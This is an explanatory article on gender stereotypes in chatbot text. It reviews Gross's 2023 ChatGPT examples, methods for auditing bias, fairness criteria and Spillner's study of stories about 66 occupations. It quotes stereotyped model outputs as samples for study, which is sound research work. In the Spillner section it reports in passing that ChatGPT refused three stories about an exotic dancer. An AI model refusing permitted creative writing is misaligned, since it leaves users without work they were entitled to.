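# Gender Stereotypes in Chatbot Writing About Careers, Professionals and Parents

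## What gender stereotyping in chatbot text is, with the 2023 ChatGPT examples

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text, and a chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. People use chatbots to write stories, job adverts, reference letters and CVs. Their prompts, the texts they send to the chatbot, nearly always leave some details open. For example, someone may ask for a story about a surgeon without saying whether the surgeon is a man or a woman. The chatbot fills in the missing details, which often follow gender stereotypes, generalised beliefs about what women and men are like, do or should do.

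Researchers study this tendency through audits, sending planned prompts to a model and analysing the answers systematically. Some of the early discussion relied on single striking answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Nicole Gross (2023), in *What ChatGPT Tells Us about Gender*, printed a set of these answers, with an artistic girl and an inventive boy, a nurturing mother and a playful father, and a professor with a beard. How much we can conclude from such answers depends largely on how a chatbot produces them.

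### How a chatbot fills in what a prompt leaves open

An LLM works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

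This drawing of tokens, called sampling, is the main reason the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a story has reached the words "The engineer picked up", and the model gives "his" a probability of 70% and "her" 30%. (These figures are invented, and a real model would give some probability to other words.) The engineer will then be a woman in about three runs in ten. Once "her" is in the text, all later probabilities depend on it, so the engineer's name, clothes and perhaps hobbies will tend to match the pronoun.

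A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. Halving it from its neutral value of 1 squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9 and the chance of "his" rises to about 84%. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so a moderate lean toward one word produces that word almost every time. Even then, answers can differ between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers group many users' requests into batches. Batch size changes with traffic and affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums.

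Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot handles details that nobody has specified. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object, such as a teapot, and stick with it, but the chatbot hasn't chosen one and only has to keep each reply consistent with the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues add that a hidden monologue, in which the chatbot noted down an object at the start, would easily fix this.

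When a chatbot makes up a professor, there is no real person whose gender it could look up. An English sentence can stay neutral by using "they" or no pronoun, but a story with a named hero, a family and a job will usually specify a gender within a line or two. Which gender appears depends on what the model's training has made likely. After initial training alone, that is roughly what would be likely in the text the model learned from. Commercial chatbots are then trained further on feedback from people or other models, which shifts the probabilities again.

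The resulting defaults can be strong and very different from human writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five variants of "write a story" to four models 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%, and Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Other features of a character are far less stable. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) sorts characters in LLM stories by properties such as how stylised or how literal they are. On two of its measures, only 13.5% and 3% of writing prompts gave the same label on every run. So a single answer may be typical of the model or rare, and reading it closely won't show which.

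### Stereotypes, traits and harm

Official bodies commonly use the United Nations definition of a gender stereotype, which the Luxembourg government quotes in its glossary entry *Stereotypes*. It defines a gender stereotype as a generalised view or preconception about the attributes of women and men, or about the roles that they have or ought to have. The word "ought" extends the definition to the idea that a mother should be gentle, as well as the idea that mothers generally are. Gender stereotypes are a current issue in human rights law. *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026) recounts that the UN committee overseeing the convention on discrimination against women adopted a general recommendation on them in October 2026.

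A stereotype in this sense is a belief, and Shanahan and colleagues think it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to a chatbot. *Judicial Gender Stereotyping and Women's Access to Justice* (Birga, 2015) distinguishes the stereotype from stereotyping, the practice of applying the belief to an individual. A text can apply a stereotype to a character whether or not the model has beliefs. EIGE, the European Union's institute for gender equality, defines stereotyping more strictly, as ascribing traits or roles to someone solely because they are a woman or a man.

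The phrase "sole basis" is hard to apply to an invented character. If a story has a girl called Lily who loves painting, no fact about Lily makes this a mistake, and many real girls love painting. Stereotyping becomes visible only across many texts. It shows when girls get paint and boys get robots more often than expected under some reasonable standard, or when changing "girl" to "boy" in an otherwise identical request changes the hobby. Researchers call two prompts that differ only in such a gender cue matched prompts.

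Psychologists sort much of the content of gender stereotypes into agency (assertiveness and achievement) and communion (warmth and care). UN Women's *Gender stereotypes* doesn't use these terms, but its lists of stereotypes follow the same division, with men as competitive, independent and confrontational, and women as cooperative, nurturing and caring. The harm in such text is easy to miss partly because none of these words is an insult.

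A text does representational harm when it portrays a group in a demeaning or limiting way. Denying someone a job or a loan is a different kind of damage, called allocation harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) criticize writers on AI for using "harm" to mean both a system's output and its effects in the world, and they propose definitions that separate the two. By their definition, an output stereotypes when it treats the members of a group as alike and as different from some other group, and treats the trait in question as a mark of really belonging. The trait can be flattering. Calling a mother a "natural caregiver" fits the definition at least as well as an insult would, because "natural" implies that caring is part of being a proper mother.

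Corvi and colleagues' view of when the harm occurs is more disputable. They say representational harm consists in entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, and that this happens as soon as the system generates the text, because the text reproduces the hierarchy. Effects on what readers believe or feel can come then or later. On this view, researchers can treat a count of stereotyped outputs as a count of harms. But anyone who thinks harm requires an affected reader will want evidence about readers, which chatbot text alone can't provide.

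Gender can enter a chatbot's output through casting, portrayal or advice, and each requires its own evidence. Casting is the assignment of a gender to a role, such as making the nurse in a story a woman. Portrayal covers the traits, clothes and ambitions given to that character. A developer could balance the casting by making half of a chatbot's fictional engineers women, but the stories could still praise the women for their warmth and the men for their inventions. Advice affects real people, because a chatbot may give different suggestions to users who mention being women than to users who mention being men. If those suggestions lead to a woman missing out on an interview, they harm her directly as well as misrepresenting women.

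### Gross's prompts and ChatGPT's answers

Gross, of the National College of Ireland's business school, published her paper in the journal *Social Sciences* in August 2023. Its reference list contains 14 prompts that she put to ChatGPT between 19 and 28 June of that year. She reports one answer to each, gives no model version and mentions no repeat runs. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times, so these answers come from older models. Gross presents them as selected illustrations, not as measurements, and asks for further and preferably empirical research into the range and depth of gender bias in LLMs.

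The exact wording of the prompts is slightly uncertain because the article's body and reference list differ. The career story answers a request about "girls and boys" in the body, but the reference list gives the request as being for a girl and a boy. Two other prompts begin with "tell me a story" in the body, but the list has "construct a story" for one and "create a story" for the other. The differences are small, but a plural can call for a different kind of story from a singular, and anyone repeating the test would have to guess which version to use.

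The paper opens with ChatGPT's answer to the question of what an economics professor looks like. ChatGPT first said that professors vary in appearance like anyone else, then offered some generalisations: a well-groomed salt-and-pepper beard, tailored suits, dress shirts and formal trousers, and a leather briefcase or satchel. Gross concludes that an economics professor, according to ChatGPT, is a man. The beard makes that a fair reading, but it is still an inference, because the passages she quotes use "they" rather than "he", and a woman could also wear the suit and carry the briefcase. A researcher who counted pronouns would classify this answer as neutral.

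The evidence for the other two professions is thinner. Asked how a CEO dresses, ChatGPT included blouses, dresses and skirts, but listed them after business suits. For nurses, it mentioned hair tied back securely and, among permitted jewellery, small earrings "for females". Gross takes this to imply that nurses are women. The phrase arguably suggests the opposite, since there would be no need to specify which nurses may wear the earrings if all nurses were assumed to be women.

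In the career story, Lily and Ethan live in a town called Harmonyville. Lily is "a creative and artistic soul" who spends hours in her room making artwork that reflects her emotions and dreams, and she grows up to be a talented artist. Ethan likes experiments, robots and coding, and he becomes an engineer whose inventions "revolutionize the world". The careers are conventional for a girl and a boy, and the story goes further than the careers require because her work expresses her inner life while his changes the world. That contrast is close to a textbook case of a gender stereotype. The story is still weak evidence about ChatGPT in general, because a model that assigned the two careers at random would make the girl the artist and the boy the engineer half the time.

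The same caution applies to the parenting story, since the prompt asked for a mother and a father. Sarah, the mother, is a natural caregiver, gentle and nurturing, who keeps little Emily well fed, clean and comfortable. Michael is fun-loving and adventurous, crawls on the floor, builds towers of blocks and pulls silly faces. A story about two parents and their skills more or less has to make them differ, so the difference itself matters less than which parent does the washing and feeding. Gross connects Sarah to what the gender philosopher Judith Butler, whose work she draws on throughout, describes as the emotional ties that oblige women to create and sustain a family.

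Another prompt was for a story about an "epic fail" at work involving a man and a woman. ChatGPT set it at an office dance competition, where Steve catches his foot in Lisa's skirt, tries to lift her off the ground and tears her shirt open, revealing a pink bra to the entire office. Steve is the clumsy one, but Gross objects that the story sexualises Lisa and leaves her with the embarrassment. Nothing in the prompt called for clothing to come off.

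Gross also asked ChatGPT directly for the typical personality traits of boys and of girls. The list for boys included independence, assertiveness, physical strength, emotional restraint and an interest in technical fields. The list for girls included empathy, nurturing, communication, cooperation and creative activities, but also resilience. The boys' list clearly emphasises agency and the girls' list communion. But because the questions asked what is typical, a correct account of the stereotypes would look much the same, and ChatGPT also warned against generalising. The answers show that ChatGPT could produce these associations, but they reveal little about how often it would apply them unasked.

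For a non-binary person, ChatGPT listed only things related to gender, such as identity, pronouns, dysphoria and activism. Gross objects that the list contains no real personality traits. The wording of the prompts may partly explain the difference from the lists for boys and girls, since those prompts used the phrase "personality traits" and the one about a non-binary person used only "traits". Her objection is stronger for the story about a transgender person's choice of career, because the topic was a career but the passages she quotes are about coming out to the family, reaching out to the LGBTQ+ community and helping others on similar journeys.

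In one case Gross's reading seems mistaken. She asked for a story of success about "a person when they had a hard time in their life", and ChatGPT wrote about a young woman named Sarah who dreams of becoming a successful writer. Gross thinks the gender-neutral pronouns should have produced a gender-diverse hero, and she treats the story as a correction of them. But in ordinary English "they" after "a person" leaves the gender open, and the model filled it in. The resulting story of a woman who triumphs over adversity counts somewhat against the idea that ChatGPT reserved success for men, even if writing is a more conventional career for her than engineering. Two of the few women in these stories are called Sarah.

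The CV advice is the part of the paper that comes closest to an experiment, because its two prompts are matched. One came from a 40-year-old woman and the other from a 40-year-old man, and both asked which skills to highlight. Gross acknowledges that the answers were similar, and reports these differences:

| Skill | Position in the woman's list | Position in the man's list |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | 9th | 3rd |
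| Communication and interpersonal skills | 3rd | 5th |
| Organisation and time management | on the list | absent |
| Project management | absent | on the list |

On Gross's reading, a woman who followed the advice would lead with soft skills and a man with hard skills. The last two rows are also suggestive, since organising one's time and managing a project draw on overlapping abilities but sound rather different to an employer. But each list is again a single draw. In the extreme case where technical skills could land anywhere in a ten-item list at random, two lists for the same person would put them six or more places apart one time in five. Real lists are surely more orderly, but without a second answer to the woman's prompt, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 3rd and 9th comes from the word "woman". It is also unclear whether the order stood for importance.

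### The argument from Austin and Butler

Gross uses the examples to support a thesis about what such text does, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Austin and on Butler. Austin held that people act by speaking. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", an example from Corvi and colleagues, the locutionary act is the words themselves, the illocutionary act is the request, and the perlocutionary effect is the result, such as someone passing the salt. Butler holds that gender is real only to the extent that people perform it, and that by repeating the roles, gestures and phrases that norms prescribe, people make those norms seem natural.

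Gross argues that LLMs learn from text in which people have long repeated gender norms, and that their answers repeat those norms. Users then carry the answers into CVs, company documents, essays, stories and conversations. Because gender norms persist through repetition, chatbot text helps produce them as well as reflecting them. Gross also expects chatbots to amplify these norms, because people who use chatbots more will circulate more chatbot text, and because the prose is fluent and sounds authoritative to users who often can't check it.

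The argument also allows for the opposite result, so the paper ends optimistically. Butler wrote of "undoing" gender, and Gross thinks chatbots could help do this if their answers treated gender as irrelevant where it has no bearing. She proposes familiar measures: more representative training data, more women and non-binary people on development teams, disclosure of data and methods, outside audits, and regulation.

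Gross's argument is weakest where it moves from the text to its effects on the world. She treats the spread of chatbot answers into CVs and documents as an illocutionary act, part of what the text does in being uttered. In the scheme of Corvi and colleagues, it would be a perlocutionary effect, which happens afterwards and might not happen at all. Gross's classification therefore makes a prediction about users look like a property of the text. When she turns to perlocutionary effects proper, she gives a table that matches phrases from ChatGPT with effects on the reader. It lists "it's important to note" as convincing or warning, for example, and "once upon a time" as entertaining. She assigned these effects herself, without asking any readers, and it would take experiments with people to find out whether stereotyped chatbot text changes what they believe or do.

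Gross explains that, in Butler's view, reiteration produces gender norms, rather than an occasional utterance or a singular event. One story about Lily and Ethan is a singular event. But Gross cites a figure of 100 million active ChatGPT users by January 2023, and if a large share of the stories they requested had a Lily and an Ethan, that would be reiteration on a scale few storytellers have reached. Applying Butler's theory to ChatGPT therefore also requires estimating how often the pattern recurs, which takes many answers to the same prompt.

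In April 2023, Hadas Kotek posted a ChatGPT example built on a sentence with two job titles that carry no grammatical gender in English. Several other people reproduced the result, according to the post *gender bias in chatgpt* (2023). *Gender trouble in language models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) returned to Butler's theory to guide an empirical audit, which found that language models encode a flawed and binary picture of gender.

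## How researchers elicit stereotypes and count them

To measure how often a chatbot's text follows a stereotype, researchers choose a prompt, send it many times, turn each answer into a label such as "woman" or "nurturing", and compare the labels with a standard. The choice made at each step can hide a stereotype or create the appearance of one.

### Choosing the prompt

The most controlled format is the forced choice, where the model has to pick one of a few answers. In a well-known early example, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) showed four models of that year sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Grammatically, "she" could be either person. They wrote 15 such sentences, swapped the jobs and pronouns to get 60 versions, and gave each version to each model three times. The models were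 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male job when it was "he".

The swapping matters because a model that always picked the first noun, or the nearest one, would show no gender pattern. Kotek and colleagues also checked that the models could follow the sentences. When the text named the doctor as Mary and the nurse as John, the models matched the pronoun to the right person 97% to 99% of the time. The format doesn't show whether a model would have picked one person if it hadn't been made to choose. The models pointed out the ambiguity in only 5% of their first answers, but three of the four mostly acknowledged it when asked in a follow-up whether the pronoun could mean the other person.

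Letting the model decline to choose a gender makes low scores harder to interpret. *SPAGBias* (2026) asked models which gender is more likely to be found in various places, with and without "neither" as an option. Adding the option sharply raised the number of non-answers, and the remaining gendered answers were for the places with the strongest leanings. A low score on such a test can mean that the model leans very little or that it nearly always declines to choose.

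Researchers can also ask a model directly who usually does a job. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked people and models who most often performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks in a given country. The advantage is that people's answers and the models' are on the same scale. But, as with Gross's questions about typical traits, an accurate answer can look stereotyped.

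Measured bias also depends on the answer format. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three small models the same questions as multiple choice, on an agreement scale and as free text. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy, a boy is scared of failing, and the question is who is bad at maths. Llama 3.1 8B chose the girl in multiple choice but answered "neither of them" in free text. Across all items, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Free text lowered the scores partly because the models more often declined to give a definite answer. On the agreement scale, stereotyped and counter-stereotyped ratings cancelled each other out in the average. Changing the order of the options sometimes reversed the direction of the measured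 bias. Larger models may give more consistent results, but Merzlyakova and colleagues did not test this.

In open generation, the prompt never mentions gender. Kazemi and colleagues asked for scripts for films, podcasts and short videos in which, for example, an Indian person performs one of the 22 roles, and then looked at the gender of the characters. This is much closer to what people use chatbots for, and the results can differ from the same model's answers to direct questions. The scripts are also harder to score, since the model may write about a group or about nobody in particular.

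Matched prompts suit questions about traits and advice, because a stable difference between the two sets of answers must come from the gender cue. When the cue is a name, it can also suggest age, ethnicity or class, so a careful audit uses several names for each gender. Comparing the two sets doesn't reveal any pattern they share. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), an LLM with neutral instructions gave male-stereotyped occupations to 67.5% of the women in its career essays and 67.5% of the men, so the comparison would show no difference even though the model strongly favoured those occupations.

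### How many repeats are enough

If an auditor asks a chatbot 30 times for a story about a surgeon and 24 of the stories feature a woman, the observed share is 80%. Another 30 stories would probably give a slightly different count. The true share is the share that endless repetitions of the same prompt would produce, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. A good method produces ranges that contain the true share in about 95% of repeated audits.

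The usual textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of stories. Here it gives 66% to 94%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that this formula is overconfident in small samples. Even with 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when all 30 stories feature a woman, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which would rule out the model ever writing about a man.

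Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is the centre plus or minus the half-width:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 24 stories out of 30, the centre is 0.766 and the half-width is 0.139, so the true share of women is between about 63% and 90%. That is good evidence that women are in the majority, but the majority could be two thirds or nearly nine tenths. For 30 out of 30, the range is 89% to 100%, which is far more sensible than a single point. For 240 out of 300, the range is 75% to 84%, so having ten times as many stories makes the range about a third as wide.

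At the other extreme, if an audit collects only one story and it features a man, the Wilson interval for the model's true male share runs from about 21% to 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports that Wilson intervals stay close to their nominal reliability with as few as three repeats, but one story may be too few for any approximation. The exact Clopper–Pearson method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious for general use, puts the lower limit at 2.5%. If a model writes about male surgeons only 5% of the time, the first story will still feature one in about one audit out of twenty.

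This kind of interval accounts only for the randomness of sampling from one prompt, not for changes in wording, so Kazemi and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each request. Stories about the same job also tend to resemble each other, so 30 stories about each of 40 jobs are not 1,200 independent observations. An auditor who treats them as independent will report too narrow an interval.

### Turning text into labels

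Counting pronouns is the simplest way to find a character's gender. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, labelled a bedtime story male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise female. Anyone can check this rule, but it would mislabel a story about a female engineer that mostly describes her grandfather. Names help when there are no pronouns, though Alex or Kim could be male or female. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, were stricter and barred their extraction program from inferring gender from a name, a job or a cultural cue. This keeps the researchers' own assumptions out of the data but leaves more characters without a label.

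How an auditor handles unlabelled texts can change the result considerably. In an invented set of 100 stories, 40 are about women, 20 are about men and 40 never reveal a gender. Women make up 67% of the characters if the auditor drops the last group, as Lum and colleagues did with stories that had no gendered pronouns, and 40% if the auditor keeps it. Kazemi and colleagues kept such texts and scored them as zero, halfway between male and female, because dropping them would exaggerate the leaning of models that often write neutrally.

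Many recent audits use a second model as the coder. Kazemi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide whether a script had a single protagonist and, if so, of what gender. It matched two human annotators 97% of the time when both had settled on a gender. That figure excludes scripts on which the annotators disagreed or saw no gender, which are presumably the difficult ones. A coder's measured accuracy also has a margin of error. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a coder that finds 88% of the true cases in a test with 30 of them, where the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 96%.

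Traits are harder to code than gender. Many studies count how often a text uses words from a lexicon, a fixed list of words for each category, such as agency or communion. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, give two short biographies that clearly differ in how much initiative they attribute to their subjects, though neither contains a word from the lists. On a test set of agentic and communal sentences, word matching was right 46.65% of the time, compared with 91.69% for a classifier they trained for the task.

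The second figure probably overstates how well the classifier works. Wan and Chang made the sentences by having GPT-3.5 rewrite lines from real biographies, once in an agentic style and once in a communal one, and then removed those that human annotators found ambiguous. Ordinary prose has many sentences that are neither, such as "She was born in Leeds", and a classifier with two categories has to label them as one or the other.

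Human raters can follow irony and plot, but they are slow, they disagree with each other, and they may hold the stereotypes being studied. Someone who knows that a character is a woman may see her as warmer, so it helps to hide the character's gender from raters. Researchers then compare the two genders, for example with the difference between their shares or a log-rate ratio (the logarithm of the ratio of one gender's rate to the other's). Some also check their word lists against human ratings.

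### Compared with what?

A count becomes a finding of bias only against a baseline. These invented figures show how much depends on it:

| Invented job | Women in the stories | Women in the workforce | Against an even split | Against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 85% | 35 points too many women | accurate |
| B | 50% | 20% | balanced | 30 points too many women |
| C | 35% | 20% | 15 points too few women | 15 points too many women |

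Two auditors could publish opposite headlines about job C from the same stories, and neither would have made a mistake.

Zheng and colleagues asked six models 30 times each to create a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That is too many by any of three possible baselines: women's share of actual chief executives (33.0%), their share of the resident population (49.8%) or an even split (50%). Thirty repeats are enough to show this even for the model with the lowest share. The size of the excess depends on the baseline, since 77% is 27 points above an even split but 44 points above the share among actual chief executives.

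The right baseline depends on what the text is for. Zheng and colleagues argue that the workforce share should not be the default, because an invented CEO is not a sample from real CEOs and the real share reflects barriers to entry and discrimination as well as choice. Kotek and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 against the defence that models merely reflect society. For a simulation of the labour market, the workforce share is the obvious standard. For stories, Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident population, because they hold that everyone who lives in a place has an equal claim to appear. They acknowledge that the words "in the United States" don't require this choice, and a writer who wants a realistic boardroom could reasonably reject it. The resident population is nearly half women, so for gender the practical dispute is between an even split and the workforce share.

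Workforce statistics also need interpretation. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) used US figures for 2025, and had to match "scientist" to an official category that covers all life, physical and social science occupations. Outside rich countries, the statistics can be unreliable. In the survey by Kazemi and colleagues, Americans' impressions of the gender mix in 12 jobs correlated at 0.95 with official figures, but Indians' impressions correlated at only 0.42. The mismatch was mostly in informal work, where official surveys undercount women.

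People's ratings of jobs are a different kind of baseline because they show whether a model follows the stereotype when it differs from the facts. Stereotypes and facts usually overlap, which limits what the comparison can reveal. In Kotek and colleagues' test, the choices for "he" agreed with ratings at 0.67 and with workforce figures at 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the same ordering of jobs. For "she", the values were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) also compared the same stories with both ratings and the US labour force.

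Researchers can also compare a model with human writers. Film and television have about three male characters for every female one, according to content analyses that Kazemi and colleagues cite. A model that matched this ratio would be no worse than screenwriters, but only about a quarter of its characters would be women. Good human text can also be hard to find. Wan and Chang had no large public collection of reference letters to use, so they substituted letters that an LLM had written from detailed biographies.

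### Sterlie's criteria: testing with right answers

Some of the argument about baselines disappears if the question has a correct answer. Nobody needs to decide how many surgeons should be women when a model has misread a sentence about one. Sterlie, Weng and Feragen (2024), in *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria*, built on this idea at the Technical University of Denmark, where Sterlie had begun the work as a student. They started from three criteria for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "qualified" and "not qualified". As Sterlie explains in DTU's *Researchers surprised by gender stereotypes in ChatGPT*, a chatbot's answers don't fall neatly into categories and often have no true answer to compare with. Their solution was to let C stand for a category that the researcher assigns to the generated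 text, A for gender and Y for the correct answer. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given":

- **Independence:** A ⊥ C. The category does not depend on gender.
- **Separation:** C ⊥ A | Y. Among cases with the same correct answer, the model's answer does not depend on gender, so its error rates are equal.
- **Sufficiency:** Y ⊥ A | C. Among cases where the model gave the same answer, the chance that the answer is correct does not depend on gender.

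To test independence, Sterlie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 3,000 stories of 30 words about people in given professions. They measured the link between gender and profession by normalised mutual information, where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

MI = H(A) + H(C) − H(A, C)

NMI = MI / √(H(A) × H(C))

GPT-4 followed the stereotype in 94% of the stories, and the normalized mutual information (NMI) was 0.426. In the United States, 51% of cafeteria attendants are women, but in the stories all of them were. Women make up 39% of mathematicians, but 93% of the mathematicians in the stories were men. GPT-4 wrote the stories at a temperature of 0.5, which makes its output less varied than the neutral setting of 1, so the percentages would probably be less extreme at 1.

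The NMI of 0.426 is high for this task, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1. Thirty rounds that yield 3,000 stories imply about 100 professions. With two genders and 100 equally common professions, H(A) is at most 1 bit and H(C) is about 6.6 bits, so a model that gave every profession one fixed gender could score no more than 0.39. The reported value is above that ceiling, so the calculation must have differed in some detail, but it still points to a very strong link between gender and profession. Independence is also an odd ideal for stories. It requires the same share of women in every profession, which no real workforce has, and a model that made every character a woman would meet it.

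In the prompt for the other two criteria, a nurse and a doctor gave different answers to a medical exam question, and the prompt then stated that "he" or "she" was right. GPT-4 had to say whether this meant the nurse or the doctor. Medical knowledge is enough to determine who was right, so the pronoun should make no difference.

| Pronoun | Nurse was right, GPT-4 chose the doctor | Doctor was right, GPT-4 chose the nurse | "Nurse" answers that were correct | "Doctor" answers that were correct |
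|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 28% | 18% | 80% | 74% |
| he | 59% | 0% | 100% | 67% |

The two middle columns test separation and the last two test sufficiency. When the pronoun was "he" and the nurse was the correct answer, GPT-4 failed to choose the nurse more than half the time. It never chose the nurse incorrectly with "he". A common rule of thumb tolerates a ratio of 0.8 or more between groups. The sufficiency columns meet that threshold, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.91, but 28% against 59% is a ratio of only 0.47. An auditor who checked only sufficiency could therefore have declared the model acceptable.

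GPT-4 got 24% of the medical questions wrong even without the nurse and doctor, and a model that is unsure of the medicine may fall back on the pronoun. Sterlie and colleagues therefore added six very easy questions. One has a doctor and a nurse working together, says that "she" performs an operation, and asks who performs it. GPT-4 made no mistakes without the pronouns. With a counter-stereotypical pronoun, it was wrong in every run on five of the six questions. The exception was the question with a male dental hygienist. With fifty runs per pronoun, the result is firm for these questions, but six questions are a small sample for a claim about the model. The method also doesn't work for requests that have no right answer, such as Sterlie's request for pupils' hobbies, where girls volunteered with animals and boys liked technology.

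### Do short tests predict stories?

Much published bias testing relies on questions that few people ask a chatbot, such as who performs the operation. Lum and colleagues call these "trick tests" and propose evaluations based on Realistic Use and Tangible Effects, or RUTEd. Their study checks whether results on the short tests predict results on the realistic ones.

In the short test, the researchers gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and recorded the probabilities that the next word would be one of 11 male or 11 female words. The test covered 40 jobs, half of them with a female majority. In the three realistic tasks, which used the same jobs, the model wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to hold the job, a profile of an imaginary software user who has it, or a simple paragraph for an English learner about someone who has it. The researchers collected 30 or 64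 texts per job and task, depending on the model.

They scored both kinds of test in three ways, where m and f are the shares of male and female results for a job, s the share that fits the job's stereotype and a the share that goes against it:

- **Neutrality:** the average of |m − f| over all jobs
- **Skew:** the average of m − f
- **Stereotype:** the average of s − a

These scores can differ sharply. A model that made every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man would have a skew of 0 and a stereotype score of 1. If it made all the nurses and carpenters women, its skew would be −1 and its stereotype score 0. In both cases, it would get the worst possible neutrality score.

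Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between the short test and the realistic tasks. The nine rank correlations, one for each combination of score and task, averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. Someone who used the short test to pick the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2 would have been right in three comparisons out of nine, the rate expected from guessing. The realistic tasks hardly predicted each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. Their 2024 preprint also included a pronoun test related to Kotek's. The published version dropped that test, added GPT-4 and Mixtral to the realistic tasks, and reached the same conclusion.

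The lack of a significant correlation is only weak evidence that the two kinds of test are unrelated. The study ran both on only seven models, since the providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral did not give access to the word probabilities. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It does show that a short test alone is not enough to choose a chatbot for bedtime stories. Despite the name, the study did not measure tangible effects on readers.

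The short test did somewhat better for individual jobs. The appendix compares the 40 jobs within each Llama 2 model, with results averaged over ten wordings of each prompt. Jobs that leaned male in the short test also tended to lean male in the realistic texts, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.66. On the stereotype score, the short test correlated well with the user profiles and the language exercises (0.67 to 0.89), but negatively with the bedtime stories in all three models.

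## Which gender chatbots give to people in different jobs

In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) asked ChatGPT for stories about 66 occupations without mentioning gender, and it wrote about female nurses and female doctors. The pronoun test by Kotek and colleagues would suggest female nurses but male doctors, since models in that test were much more likely to pick a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she".

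### Spillner's 66 occupations

Spillner used a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023. She told the model it was a short-story writer and asked for "a story about a day in the life of a" doctor, hairdresser and so on. She ran 30 rounds of 66 occupations, which should give 1,980 stories, but the total is 2,102 in her results and slides and 2,135 in her methods section. Both totals are higher because she kept some test stories generated earlier with the same prompt. She doesn't explain in the paper why the two totals differ.

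The main result doesn't depend on either total. For the overall count, Spillner used 27 stories per occupation because she had only 27 for "exotic dancer", which ChatGPT refused to write about three times. Of these 1,782 stories, 1,171 (66%) had a female main character, 609 had a male one, and two left the gender open or meant the character to be non-binary.

Her baseline was a set of ratings from a 2003 study by Kennison and Trofe, in which people judged how likely a person with a given job was to be female (1) or male (7). Half of the 66 jobs leaned female in these ratings and half leaned male. A model that copied the ratings, or even exaggerated them in both directions, would have written about roughly as many men as women. The surplus of women came from some of the male-rated jobs:

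| People's rating | ChatGPT's stories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Only women in all but five jobs | Hairdresser, florist, nanny, nurse |
| Male | Mostly men | Butcher, carpenter, bartender, computer programmer |
| Male | Close to an even split | Banker, chef, executive, pilot, professor |
| Male | At most 20% men | Doctor, dentist, attorney, lawyer, research scientist, astronaut, tattooist |

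No job switched from female in the ratings to male in the stories. Spillner notes that the jobs that switched from male to female tend to have high status and that many of those that stayed male are blue-collar. Tattooists and computer programmers don't fit this pattern very well.

The reversals are large enough to hold despite the small number of stories per job. Women featured in 97% of the 30 stories about doctors, with a Wilson interval of about 83% to 99%. Spillner's other claim, that the stories exaggerate female stereotypes beyond what people believe, is less certain because it depends on converting ratings to percentages. A rating of 2 is taken to mean 17% men, but someone who gives hairdressers a 2 may not expect one in six of them to be a man.

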